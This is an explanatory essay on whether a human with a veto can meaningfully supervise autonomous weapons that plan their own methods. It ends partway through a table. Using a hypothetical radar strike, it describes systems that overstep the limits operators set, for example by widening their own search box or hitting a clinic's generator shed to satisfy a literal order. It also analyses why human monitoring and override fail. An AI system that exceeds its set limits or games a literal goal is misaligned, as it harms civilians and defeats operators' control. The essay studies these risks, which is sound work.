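# Whether a human operator can meaningfully supervise a weapon that chooses its own methods

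## What it means for a weapon to choose its own methods

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) finds this definition in the United States' policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, and a nearly identical one in the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Radar-guided guns that find and shoot down incoming missiles meet the definition and have been in service since the early 1980s, mostly in places with few civilians and against targets that are military by nature. Sari expects machine learning to expand both the kinds of targets these weapons attack and the kinds of places where they are used.

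States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members work by consensus. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that work together and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces the group's wording.

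All of these definitions cover how a weapon selects and attacks targets, but not how it gets to that point. A commander can give a weapon a goal and let its software choose the route, timing, sequence, sensor, munition or some intermediate target. This is usually called choice of methods. Whether a person who watches such a weapon and may stop it usefully controls it depends a good deal on how much of that choice the weapon has. The standard terms describe this degree of choice poorly.

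### Who approves the attack

The best-known version of the "loop" vocabulary comes from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that argues for a ban. A weapon with a human *in* the loop attacks only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop selects targets and uses force by itself, while an operator watches and can override it by stopping or reversing an action it has chosen. A weapon with the human *out* of the loop selects targets and uses force with no human input or interaction.

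Human Rights Watch (2013) later matched these categories to the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" is an on-the-loop weapon, while its "autonomous weapon system" can be either on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch preferred the term "fully autonomous weapon", which covers all out-of-the-loop weapons and those on-the-loop weapons with so little human supervision that they are effectively unsupervised.

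The categories sort weapons only by what happens when force is released. Nobody takes part after a soldier has laid a landmine, so by the loop test it is as far out as a weapon can be. But it chooses nothing. Sari points out that a mine applies no discriminating criteria and compares no alternatives; it reacts to whatever sets it off. A drone, by contrast, might spend the night working out its own approach, switch sensors when fog comes in, wait for a patrol to pass, and finally show an operator an "approve" button. That drone counts as having a human in the loop, even though it has made nearly every decision itself.

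*Losing Humanity* includes a remark by Nick Jennings, a specialist in control systems, who told a reporter that nobody should want drones selecting targets and "working out how best to carry out an attack". Selecting a target and choosing how to attack it are separate worries. Human Rights Watch went on to describe the power at stake as the power to decide when to fire, which leaves out the choice of method.

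### Four things an operator can hand over

It helps to split what a person can delegate into four parts:

1. **The aim point**: where the weapon strikes a target that a person has already picked.
2. **The target within a profile**: which particular object the weapon attacks, out of everything that fits a description in sensor data (the target profile).
3. **The plan**: the route, timing, sequence and means.
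4. **The mission parameters**: the goal and limits themselves, such as target type, area, duration and number of attacks.

A hypothetical mission shows how different these are. It is 04:30, and the order is to "disable this air-defence radar by 06:00". The radar is on a truck, on a ridge above a harbour town.

Suppose the operator delegates only the aim point. The operator has already decided to attack this truck, at these coordinates, with one missile, from the north, at 05:50. The missile homes on the truck's radar transmissions and adjusts its final approach by a few metres to hit the antenna and not the cab. Sari's real example is the American HARM, which also homes on radar emissions. When fired at a radar that its crew has already identified, it refines the point of impact but does not select the target.

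Now suppose the truck drives away at 04:40. The operator no longer knows where it is, so they draw a box ten kilometres on a side, load a profile (radars of this model, transmitting in this band), specify a search pattern, allow one attack and set the weapon to end its search at 06:00. The weapon chooses which emitter to attack. The order was to destroy a particular radar, but the profile can only describe a type, so if the enemy has two such radars in the box, the weapon may destroy the wrong one. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter piece by Sari for the Lieber Institute, makes the more basic point that a correct judgment about a category does not settle what a sensor has found. For example, mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but a vehicle identified as one may be an ice-cream van.

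To delegate the plan, the operator keeps the same box, deadline and limit of one attack, but gives the software four small aircraft and the order to disable the radar. The radar has stopped transmitting, so the aircraft can't find it by listening for its signal. The software might send one aircraft high over the harbour to tempt the crew into switching the radar on, hold the others low in a valley, and strike at 05:35. Or it might detect that the radar truck is drawing power from a generator shed down the slope, and blow up the shed because it is easier to reach. That would disable the radar by cutting its power, and the weapon would have stayed inside the box, kept to one attack and met the deadline. But if the shed also powers the town's clinic, the attack would fulfil the literal order and also cut off the clinic's power, which nobody wanted.

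In this version, the operator decided what had to stop working, where the weapon could act and by when, and the machine decided how. Its plan to hit the shed meant that it also chose the target. The operator could have prevented that with a tighter profile (attack the radar vehicle only), but only by thinking of sheds beforehand.

The last case is a weapon that can change its own mission parameters. If it has found no radar by 05:55, it might move the search box three kilometres east, over the town. It might also keep searching past 06:00, or accept the battery's command vehicle as a substitute for a radar. None of the limits the operator set before launch would bind it, so it could redefine the mission itself.

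Governments have noticed this last kind of delegation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the same CCW expert group, would have states ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. The word "significantly" leaves room for smaller changes. Operators can also write flexibility into the order. If the operator orders a weapon to widen its search box by two kilometres if no emitter appears by 05:45, a weapon that does so stays within the limits the operator set. Türkiye put a similar reading on record just before the group adopted its final report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorized. On that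 reading, the weapon could make its own plan within those parameters.

### Definitions that turn on the target, and definitions that turn on the plan

The CCW characterization gives an odd result when applied to the radar mission. The group's working drafts excluded any system whose target a person had specifically determined. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before adoption that a "specific group of targets" means something like a particular formation that personnel have themselves identified, and that a system is not excluded if it chooses its own target within a class of objects. The American directive draws a similar line, calling a weapon "semi-autonomous" if its makers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

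So a weapon that flies a scripted search pattern and dives on the first matching emitter is an autonomous weapon system, but one that plans its own raid, including decoys, against a single radar picked by a human is apparently not, even though it has far more choice of methods. Drawing the line at the target is reasonable, since much of the law on attacks concerns what a party may attack. But the distinction holds only if the plan is limited to the chosen target. If the software may also strike a generator shed on its way to the goal, nobody has picked that target in advance, and the exclusion for human-picked targets presumably stops applying.

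Some official definitions do depend on whether the system chooses the plan. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine publication from the British Ministry of Defence, distinguished automated systems, which follow predefined rules and so have predictable output, from autonomous ones, which understand "higher-level intent and direction" and are capable of "deciding a course of action, from a number of alternatives". The ministry added that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft would be predictable, although individual actions might not be. This fairly describes the radar mission when the plan is left to the weapon.

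The trouble was that the definition required "understanding". The ministry wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were not likely to for many years, if at all, and that Britain had no intention of developing them. That was an easy promise to make when only a weapon capable of understanding would count as fully autonomous. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, called the definition "narrow and futuristic". Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to Parliament, also thought that the phrase about intent deserved the criticism it received. The ministry has since withdrawn the publication.

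The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* says an autonomous system directs itself by "choosing the behavior it follows to reach a human-directed goal". An automatic system, by contrast, can follow a path and correct for small disturbances, but cannot work out the path from a goal. The roadmap lists four levels of autonomy: human operated, human delegated, human supervised and fully autonomous. A fully autonomous system "receives goals from humans and translates them into tasks", which means that humans delegate the planning to it. Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, similarly defines an autonomous system as one that uses AI to determine its own course of action, as quoted by POST, Parliament's science and technology office. A 2012 US Defense Science Board report, cited in Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), describes actions that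 are "self-governing" within specified boundaries.

Software with a map, a list of permitted moves and a way to compare outcomes would qualify in each of these cases, even if it understood nothing.

### Preprogrammed, and still choosing

A common objection to human-out-of-the-loop weapons is that they run solely on preprogrammed algorithms. People contribute only before launch, when they write the code, choose the target profile, and set the area and time limits. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, made a similar point even about a defensive gun with an operator present, saying that the human takes part mainly "in the initial programming of the robot".

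This matters because situations change and people can rethink what they are doing. Suppose that at 05:45 two ambulances pull up beside the radar truck. An operator who sees them can ask whether the commander would still want the strike. The weapon can apply only what people gave it, so if nobody foresaw parked ambulances, it has nothing to apply to them. The Department of Defense acknowledged this limit in its roadmap, which says that artificial systems cannot reconsider a problem in light of the commander's intent and that algorithms that excel at the problems they were built for may "fail badly" at others.

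A weapon can choose its own methods even if people fixed everything in advance, because something can be fixed in advance without being written down in advance. Three kinds of software show the difference.

A **fixed rule** pairs conditions with actions. For example, a weapon that attacks radars might dive if a signal matches an entry in its library, and climb and resume the search if the signal stops. An engineer could list every such pairing. The operator may not know which radar will switch on, but knows how the weapon will respond.

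A **search-based planner** generates its own plans instead of choosing from such a list. Its programmers supply the permitted moves, a model of the terrain and the defences, and a formula that scores any plan. The software then compares the scores of the plans it generates and carries out the best one it has found. Car navigation works the same way, producing routes that nobody at the mapping company wrote down. If a route has ten points at which the aircraft can take one of three headings, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes. With five possible departure times and a choice of two munitions, there are 590,490 plans, and a real planner has many more options. The programmers fixed the whole procedure before launch, but they did not see the plan it produces, and if the radar moves at 05:20 the software can produce a new plan that no human has seen either.

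A **trained model** goes a step further, because people do not write its decision procedure. They pick a structure with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, run it through examples or simulated missions, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers until the results are good enough. The numbers can be fixed at launch, like hand-written rules, and the model will then respond the same way to the same sensor data unless its designers built in randomness. Still, no engineer can tell from the numbers what the model will do over a harbour in fog, and if the training rewarded success in simulation, the model may have learned manoeuvres that nobody taught it.

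All three are preprogrammed in the sense that matters to the objection, since no person contributes anything after launch. In the American roadmap, "preprogrammed" refers only to fixed rules, which causes some of the confusion. The planner and the trained model also choose, in the sense that matters to a supervisor, because they produce actions that nobody listed. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of these weapons, combined both points in a definition that Human Rights Watch cites: an autonomous robot operates in open and unstructured surroundings, and a program still controls it.

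The word "preprogrammed" begins to be inaccurate in one case, when a model keeps adjusting its parameters during the mission, because people have then fixed only how it learns. The roadmap anticipated systems that develop modified strategies for themselves, on the ground that nobody can program every contingency beforehand. The CCW draft of December 2025 names this kind of learning as one way a weapon might alter its own parameters.

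### Weapons in service

The Phalanx, a ship's gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980, searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, then checks whether it has hit them. It appears to meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon system. But Sari reports that Britain suggested in the 2018 CCW talks that the Phalanx detects targets using parameters set by its controller and does not select them by reasoning of its own. Human Rights Watch classes it as automatic. The Phalanx clearly does not choose its own methods, because it is fixed to a ship and has only one way of dealing with a missile.

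Loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack, have more latitude. Users of Israel's Harpy, which Human Rights Watch included in its 2012 list of precursors, can launch it without knowing where any radar is. According to the Lieber Institute, it orbits, compares the emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile signatures, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. In this version of the radar mission, the operator delegates the choice of target but little of the plan. The Harpy follows fixed rules, and any surprise comes from what turns up in the search area.

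The SPICE-250, a guided weapon from the Israeli firm Rafael, has recognition software that learns before a strike what types of target look like. In flight, the software matches the view from the weapon's camera against what it has learned. The Lieber Institute notes that such software relies on proxy features, visible traits that stand in for the ones that matter legally. This learning affects what the weapon identifies as a target, but it need not let the weapon decide how to conduct the attack. Even the choice of a secondary target follows a policy that the user defines. The label "AI-guided" is therefore not a reliable sign that a weapon chooses its own methods.

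People most often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as the example of a drone that hunts fully independently. A United Nations panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and credited it with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari observes that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not show that the drone carried out the earlier stages of targeting, such as building up a picture of a target and confirming that it is lawful to attack. Sari judges that no deployed weapon yet runs the whole targeting process on board, because these weapons lack the computing power and the access to wider intelligence.

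In published accounts, these weapons have most of their freedom in finding a target and little in making a plan. The American roadmap went further and described teams of unmanned vehicles that coordinate among themselves without human oversight, while people shift from "direct control of any single vehicle" to decisions about the team. A person supervising four aircraft that are improvising a raid on a radar has to work out what they are doing before deciding whether to stop them, whereas a Phalanx operator already knows the one thing the weapon can do next.

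## The case that human override is a weak check

Several critics hold that a person supervising a weapon like the one in the radar mission has little real control over it, even with a working stop button. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave the reasons in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, long before such weapons existed.

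### Wiener on machines that outrun their operators

Wiener disputed the popular assumption that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a checkers-playing machine. Its programmers chose the factors it considered, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, but it adjusted the weight of each factor by comparing games it had won with games it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that nobody had foreseen.

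Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they might not do so until long after the machine had finished its task. An attempt to override it may then come too late, just as a driver who sees a wall and brakes may hit it before the car stops.

He also argued that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because the operator may lack the information to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the body sends back no reliable signals about its position, so the patient falls over. He wrote that when a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

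Wiener thought that learning machines would probably help run a push-button war one day, and that they would have to train on war games because a real war might leave no one alive to learn from it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while losing everything the country cared about. The strike on the generator shed in the radar mission is a small example of this problem.

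The point about speed doesn't apply to every weapon. The radar mission lasts ninety minutes, the aircraft spend much of that time waiting, and a person could call them back at almost any moment. The point about information applies to slow weapons too, and more strongly when the weapon does more of the planning.

### What later critics added

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey (2018) ranked human control in five levels, from a person who deliberates about a target before starting any attack to a program that attacks alone. The fourth level is a program that attacks unless a human vetoes it within a limited time, and Sharkey called it unacceptable. He thinks that treating the operator's silence as approval undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. A short deadline also pushes people from careful reasoning into quick, automatic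 reasoning, which ignores missing evidence. An operator in a hurry may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter, without looking around and seeing that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats.

Sharkey goes further than the case against override requires. He also rejected the third level, at which a human must approve every target the program selects, because operators tend to accept what a computer proposes. If he is right, requiring that approval would not solve the problem either.

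Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, builds on Wiener. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she observes that people can specify the outcome they want from a neural network, but they can't control how it gets there and may not be able to follow it. An officer who receives a dubious order from a commander knows something about the commander's training, preferences and biases, and can use that knowledge to decide whether to object. An operator has no comparable knowledge of a trained model, and frequent software updates may prevent them from ever learning how it behaves. Schwarz fears that people in this position will gradually lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing, though she presents this as a risk and does not measure it. In a shorter version on the International Committee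 of the Red Cross's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), she accepts that "meaningful human control" could still be a useful legal standard, but doubts that meeting it would leave the operator able to make a real moral choice.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 air defence systems and argues that decades of developing, testing and using automated features have gradually reduced human control. The failures it studies include the shooting down of an Iran Air airliner. It cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems, so governments could easily come to regard the operators' limited role as normal. However, air defence operators often have only seconds to act. Someone watching a weapon plan its own raid might have much more time, but would also have much more to understand, so the history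 of air defence doesn't settle how well they would do.

In a 2016 memorandum to CCW delegates, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch and IHRC (the Harvard clinic that helped write *Losing Humanity*) argued that people should control individual attacks and not simply overall operations. By that standard, someone who launches the four aircraft and watches them work may control the mission without controlling any attack in it. The two groups also argued that empathy can restrain killing only if humans decide whom to target and when to fire, and concluded that only a ban could guarantee such control.

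Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, objects to what it calls digital dehumanisation, in which machines reduce people to data and act on the result. The weapon has already reduced people to data by the time an operator can veto its choice, so on this view even a perfectly reliable override would leave something wrong. Unlike most of the other criticisms, this one does not depend on how often overrides work.

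### Six things that all have to go right

Suppose a weapon is about to attack something it shouldn't. An operator with a veto will prevent the harm only if all of the following hold:

1. The operator notices that something is wrong. In the radar mission, the switch from the truck to the shed has to appear on a screen that somebody is looking at.
2. The operator understands the plan well enough to see where it leads, which here means knowing that the shed also powers the clinic.
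3. The operator reaches a judgment that is independent of the machine's. If the only evidence about the shed is the weapon's own label, "military generator", the operator is checking the machine's answer against itself.
4. There is enough time to do this before the strike.
5. The stop command reaches the weapon.
6. The operator has the authority to call off the attack and is willing to use it, even at 05:35 with a 06:00 deadline and a commander who wants the radar gone.

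For control to be meaningful, Sharkey says the operator must be aware of the target area, be able to react to changes, think actively, have time to deliberate and have a means of stopping the attack quickly.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He had a working radio and full authority, but all his information pointed the same way. The mistake was human, and Ramos tells the story to argue for keeping humans in lethal decisions, though he also thinks that software able to flag contradictions might have helped him. A supervisor who sees only the weapon's own data about its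 target is in a worse position than Ramos was, with one source instead of three.

Suppose each of the six conditions holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the operator would stop about 11 of 20 wrong attacks. To stop 18 of the 20, each condition would have to hold more than 98% of the time.

The calculation assumes that each condition holds nine times in ten given that the ones before it hold. If nine in ten were instead each condition's overall rate, the answer would depend on how often the failures coincide. The veto would work 90% of the time if the conditions always failed together, perhaps because an exhausted operator missed everything, but only 40% of the time if no two ever failed together.

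Human override is a weak check, but stopping 11 out of 20 wrong attacks could save many lives. Failing almost half the time is not enough reason to remove it.

However, the calculation leaves out two drawbacks of human override. One is that the operator can veto justified attacks. If the same weapon also makes 80 justified attacks and the operator mistakenly stops one in ten, 8 are lost. This might not matter much if the target can still be attacked the next day, but it matters a great deal if the weapon is defending a ship from missiles. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives ship self-defence as an example of a task where having a human in the loop can worsen performance.

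Designers and commanders may also relax because a human is watching. Engineers might test less, or a commander might draw a larger search box. The same War on the Rocks article warns that control can be an illusion that distracts people from other solutions. If a veto works 53% of the time, its benefit disappears when the number of attempted wrong attacks rises from 20 to about 43. This break-even figure is not evidence that designers actually relax that much.

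### Why choosing the plan makes it worse

When a weapon chooses only its target, the operator mainly has to judge whether that target is legitimate. This can be hard, but sometimes a good picture is enough. When the weapon chooses its plan, the operator has to judge a series of steps, and the harm may not be visible in any of them.

The operator of the four aircraft would see the first climbing over the harbour, the second and third holding in the valley, and the fourth moving down the slope. None of this would look alarming, but the first aircraft is bait, and if the radar's battery fires at it, debris could fall on the town. An operator could check every movement on the screen and still miss the danger, because it comes from how the enemy will respond. Similarly, a picture of the shed doesn't show the clinic.

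An operator also has more trouble noticing that something is wrong when a weapon chooses its own methods. A Phalanx that turned towards the town would look wrong at once, but an aircraft flying away from the radar might be malfunctioning or setting up a better approach. Wiener anticipated this problem when he wrote that automation takes away the operator's understanding of the machine's "real tactical intentions".

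Replanning gives the operator more to understand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software goes through three versions of its plan, and the operator has to understand all of them, with a 90% chance of understanding each. The chance of understanding all three is 73%, and the chance of a successful veto falls from 53% to 43%.

Stopping a plan halfway also doesn't undo what it has already done. Once the bait has drawn the battery's fire, calling off the strike won't stop the debris from falling or make the enemy less alert. The best time to intervene was several minutes earlier, when the plan looked most harmless.

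### Adding the parts of control together

A different way of thinking about control comes from Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They study software that a state releases to choose its own targets and actions in computer networks. They grade each system from 0 to 1 on how well the state that deploys it understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit it afterwards. They then take a weighted sum:

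Control = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

Override has the largest weight. The pass mark rises with the likelihood that the targets are civilian and is 0.875 in the main example.

In a summed score, high marks on one part can make up for low marks on another, as Nayak and colleagues point out. A system with full marks on everything else and only 0.60 for override scores 0.88 and passes, even though their standard for override is about 0.93. They therefore require a check on each part as well as on the total.

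A worse system can also pass on its total score, even though its operator could never veto anything before the damage was done. A system scores zero for time if its actions become irreversible at the moment anyone can see them, but with full marks for everything else it still scores 0.90, which is again a pass. The separate check on each part would catch this as well.

When the parts are multiplied, as in the chain of six conditions, each part can act as a veto because a single zero makes the result zero. The result also can never be higher than the weakest part. Multiplying the grades in the cyber paper would not give a probability, because the grades are not frequencies, and Nayak and colleagues call both the grades and the weights illustrative. The choice of formula also makes no difference to the eleven real operations they scored, since each fell short on all five parts.

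Strength elsewhere can't make up for a missing link in the veto, but it can make the weapon safer overall. An operator who understands the plan perfectly but has no time to act can't stop the attack. But if tighter limits and better testing cut the 20 wrong attacks in the earlier example to 5, and nobody could stop any of those, 5 would happen, compared with about 9 under the original veto. A weighted sum can therefore make sense as a rough score for everything people do to control a weapon, provided that nobody reads a high total as evidence that the override works.

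### Poor supervision, or supervision as such

The obvious objection is that this argument applies only to bad supervision. Engineers and commanders can work on each of the six conditions. They can build clearer displays, give the operator a second sensor, promise not to punish people for stopping an attack, and design the weapon to hold fire if it loses contact.

Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes a broader version of this case in *The End of the Loop* (2026). Replying to Schwarz, DiNapoli calls it a "logical fallacy" to conclude that control is illusory because people can't independently evaluate the machine's decisions. DiNapoli argues that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument, and that someone overseeing a drone swarm can see what it has done and correct it, even if they can't follow each drone. DiNapoli also counts design and testing as forms of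 control, and says that less human involvement at one stage requires more at another. The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, another post on the committee's blog, similarly treats human involvement in a weapon's operation as separate from control over it.

Armies have always used weapons with no override. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, but it makes the choices that matter before firing. An operator who delegates the plan leaves those choices to the weapon, which could decide partway through a mission that hitting a generator shed would be an easier way to carry out the order.

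DiNapoli is right that a supervisor need not repeat all the machine's work, but the comparison to a conductor makes the supervisor's position look stronger than it is. A conductor has the score, hears a wrong note immediately, and can let it pass because it harms no one. The person overseeing the swarm may learn about a wrong strike only from its results. Stopping the swarm then helps a lot if it has fifty attacks left to make, but not at all if it was allowed only one.

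DiNapoli and Schwarz also disagree less than it seems. DiNapoli defines meaningful control as the ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes, and he accepts that control is an illusion when even the developers don't understand how a system produces its output. He doesn't count pressing a button whenever a light comes on as meaningful control. Unlike Schwarz, though, he thinks extensive testing can supply enough of the missing understanding.

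In *Filling the Empty Box*, the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini accept that supervision with a veto might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. But they treat learned decision-making, swarming and loitering as strong reasons to have a human choose the targets, because these abilities make a weapon less predictable. These abilities are also much of what allows a weapon to choose its own methods, so override looks adequate mostly for weapons with little choice of methods.

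The best reply to the objection is that good supervision would slow the weapon down. On the radar mission, the software could present its whole plan at 05:00, an analyst could check the shed against a map of the town's power lines, and the operator could have twenty minutes to think. But a weapon that waits for the operator to approve its plan has a human in the loop and no longer relies on override. If the radar then moved at 05:20, the aircraft would have to circle while everyone started again. A commander might well accept that delay for one radar on a ridge, but a commander who bought the weapon because it can replan faster than people is much less likely to, and that commander's operator will be left with the weak version of the veto.

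## The case for control through limits set before launch

An operator has to notice a bad attack, understand it and get a command through in time to veto it. Limits that people set before launch don't depend on any of this. If the software in the radar mission can't search outside its box, nobody has to be watching to stop it from moving on to the town. On this view, people control a weapon mainly by limiting what it can do, and they control it well if they could accept anything it might do within those limits.

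The most detailed account of such limits comes from a joint project of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know at launch which object will set off an attack, or when or where. They think the user has enough control if the user can be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where it is used, and if the decision to use force still reflects the user's own judgement and intent.

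### Three groups of limits

Some of the limits that Boulanin and colleagues describe are settings on the weapon itself, which they call its parameters of use. These include the type of target, the task, the area, the duration, and the number and type of munitions. In the radar mission, the settings would be the target profile, the ten-kilometre box, the 06:00 deadline and the single permitted attack. The user can also load a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, and set a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area.

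Other limits apply to the environment. A commander can restrict the weapon to areas without civilians, or keep civilians out with exclusion zones at sea and in the air and with fences and warnings on land. These measures have a mixed record. Armies fenced and signposted minefields for decades, but this protected civilians so poorly that many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

The remaining group covers human-machine interaction, meaning a person's ability to supervise the weapon and intervene. It includes override, which is one safeguard among several and requires many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots: one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. If the four aircraft in the radar mission carried one payload each, they would need nine people, whereas a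 limit on the search area needs nobody after launch.

Each group can partly make up for weaknesses in the others. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, the user can narrow the target profile and rely more on fail-safes. If a ship faces many missiles at once, its operator will be too slow to judge each one, so the limits on the weapon and its surroundings must be stricter.

But Boulanin and colleagues doubt that settings alone would be enough in most fighting. A bridge, for example, may be a lawful target only while enemy troops are about to cross it, and a target profile describes the bridge but not how it is being used. They conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable conditions. So even these advocates of limits would keep the override, but not as the only safeguard.

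The experts at the project's workshop in June 2019 disagreed about how long the limits would be needed. Some saw them as a response to immature technology and thought better weapons might one day make them unnecessary. Others thought the law requires people to make certain judgements however good the technology becomes. Both sides accepted all three groups of measures for now.

### Why the size and length of a search matter

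Boulanin and colleagues argue that weapons generally become less predictable as they search larger areas for longer. The resulting risk can grow quickly.

Suppose a weapon is hunting radar trucks, and civilian lorries that look like them appear at a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour. The weapon mistakes one in ten of these lorries for a radar. Then:

Expected wrong attacks = look-alikes per km² per hour × area in km² × hours × chance of misidentifying each

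A one-hour search of 10 square kilometres gives 0.01 × 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 wrong attacks, or about one every hundred missions. With equally accurate software, a ten-hour search of 100 square kilometres gives 0.01 × 100 × 10 × 0.1 = 1, or one per mission. At the same rates, the radar mission, which searches 100 square kilometres for 80 minutes, would produce about 0.13 wrong attacks.

This assumes that lorries appear at a steady rate across the whole box, that none were there at the start, that the weapon examines each of them once, and that its error rate never changes. It also assumes that the weapon has enough munitions to attack everything it takes for a radar and that nobody intervenes. If the arrivals and the mistakes are independent, the larger search has a 63% chance of at least one wrong attack. The average number of wrong attacks is higher, at 1, because some missions would have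 two or more. Allowing only one attack per mission would lower that average to 0.63 or less.

By comparison, the veto in the earlier example, which works 53% of the time, would reduce the average from 1 to 0.47. To match the smaller search through better software alone, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate from one in ten to one in a thousand.

However, the smaller search is safer partly because the weapon searches less. A commander who replaced the large search with a hundred small ones would again expect one wrong attack. Shrinking the box reduces the number of wrong attacks *per radar destroyed* only if intelligence gives good reason to think that the radar is in the smaller box, or if fewer lorries pass through it.

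### The rules the Red Cross wants

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, sets out the limits that the committee wants in a treaty. The committee wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons. An ICRC official stressed in August 2026 that it was not asking for a ban on all of them (Al-Monitor, 2026).

An unpredictable weapon is one whose user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain how it functions and what effects it will have. The ICRC expects this category to include weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms. It is especially worried about weapons that keep learning after activation.

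The other is any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC argues that a person's legal status can change within seconds and that the signs are often ambiguous. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire.

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under strict conditions. A treaty would limit how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of attacks they can make, and would confine them to situations without civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. Where that isn't feasible, they would need an effective way to destroy or neutralize themselves.

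Limits set before launch could also restrict a weapon to objects that are military "by nature". International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, allows attacks on an object if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars usually qualify because of what they are. Other objects qualify only because of where they are, or how someone is using them or intends to use them. The ICRC repeated its call for the "by nature" restriction in August 2026, after it had disappeared from the draft under discussion in the CCW. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon launched while the bus was carrying soldiers could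 still hit it after the civilians were back on board.

All these rules rest on the ICRC's view that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because after that the weapon can select and strike targets without anyone making a further legal judgement. The user therefore has to judge in advance whether "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. Nobody could do this for a weapon that might hit anything anywhere, but tight limits reduce the possible strikes to a range that a person can realistically think through.

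In the radar mission, the restriction to objects that are military by nature would protect the generator shed. The radar is military by nature, but the shed, which powers both the radar and a clinic, could be a target only because of its use. The rule about civilians would probably forbid the whole mission, since a box of 100 square kilometres next to a harbour town is likely to contain houses, farms and roads. The ICRC says its proposals reflect how armed forces already use most of these weapons. That may be true of ships' guns and anti-radar missiles, but the proposals would heavily restrict an army that wants to use autonomous weapons in or near towns.

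### Who chooses the target inside the box

Limits on where and how long a weapon may operate do not settle who picks the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* addresses this by adapting Sharkey's five levels of human control and specifying when each would be acceptable.

| Level | What people and software do | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
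| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere, as the default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Against targets that people chose while planning, or in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person can veto | Only for purely defensive systems |
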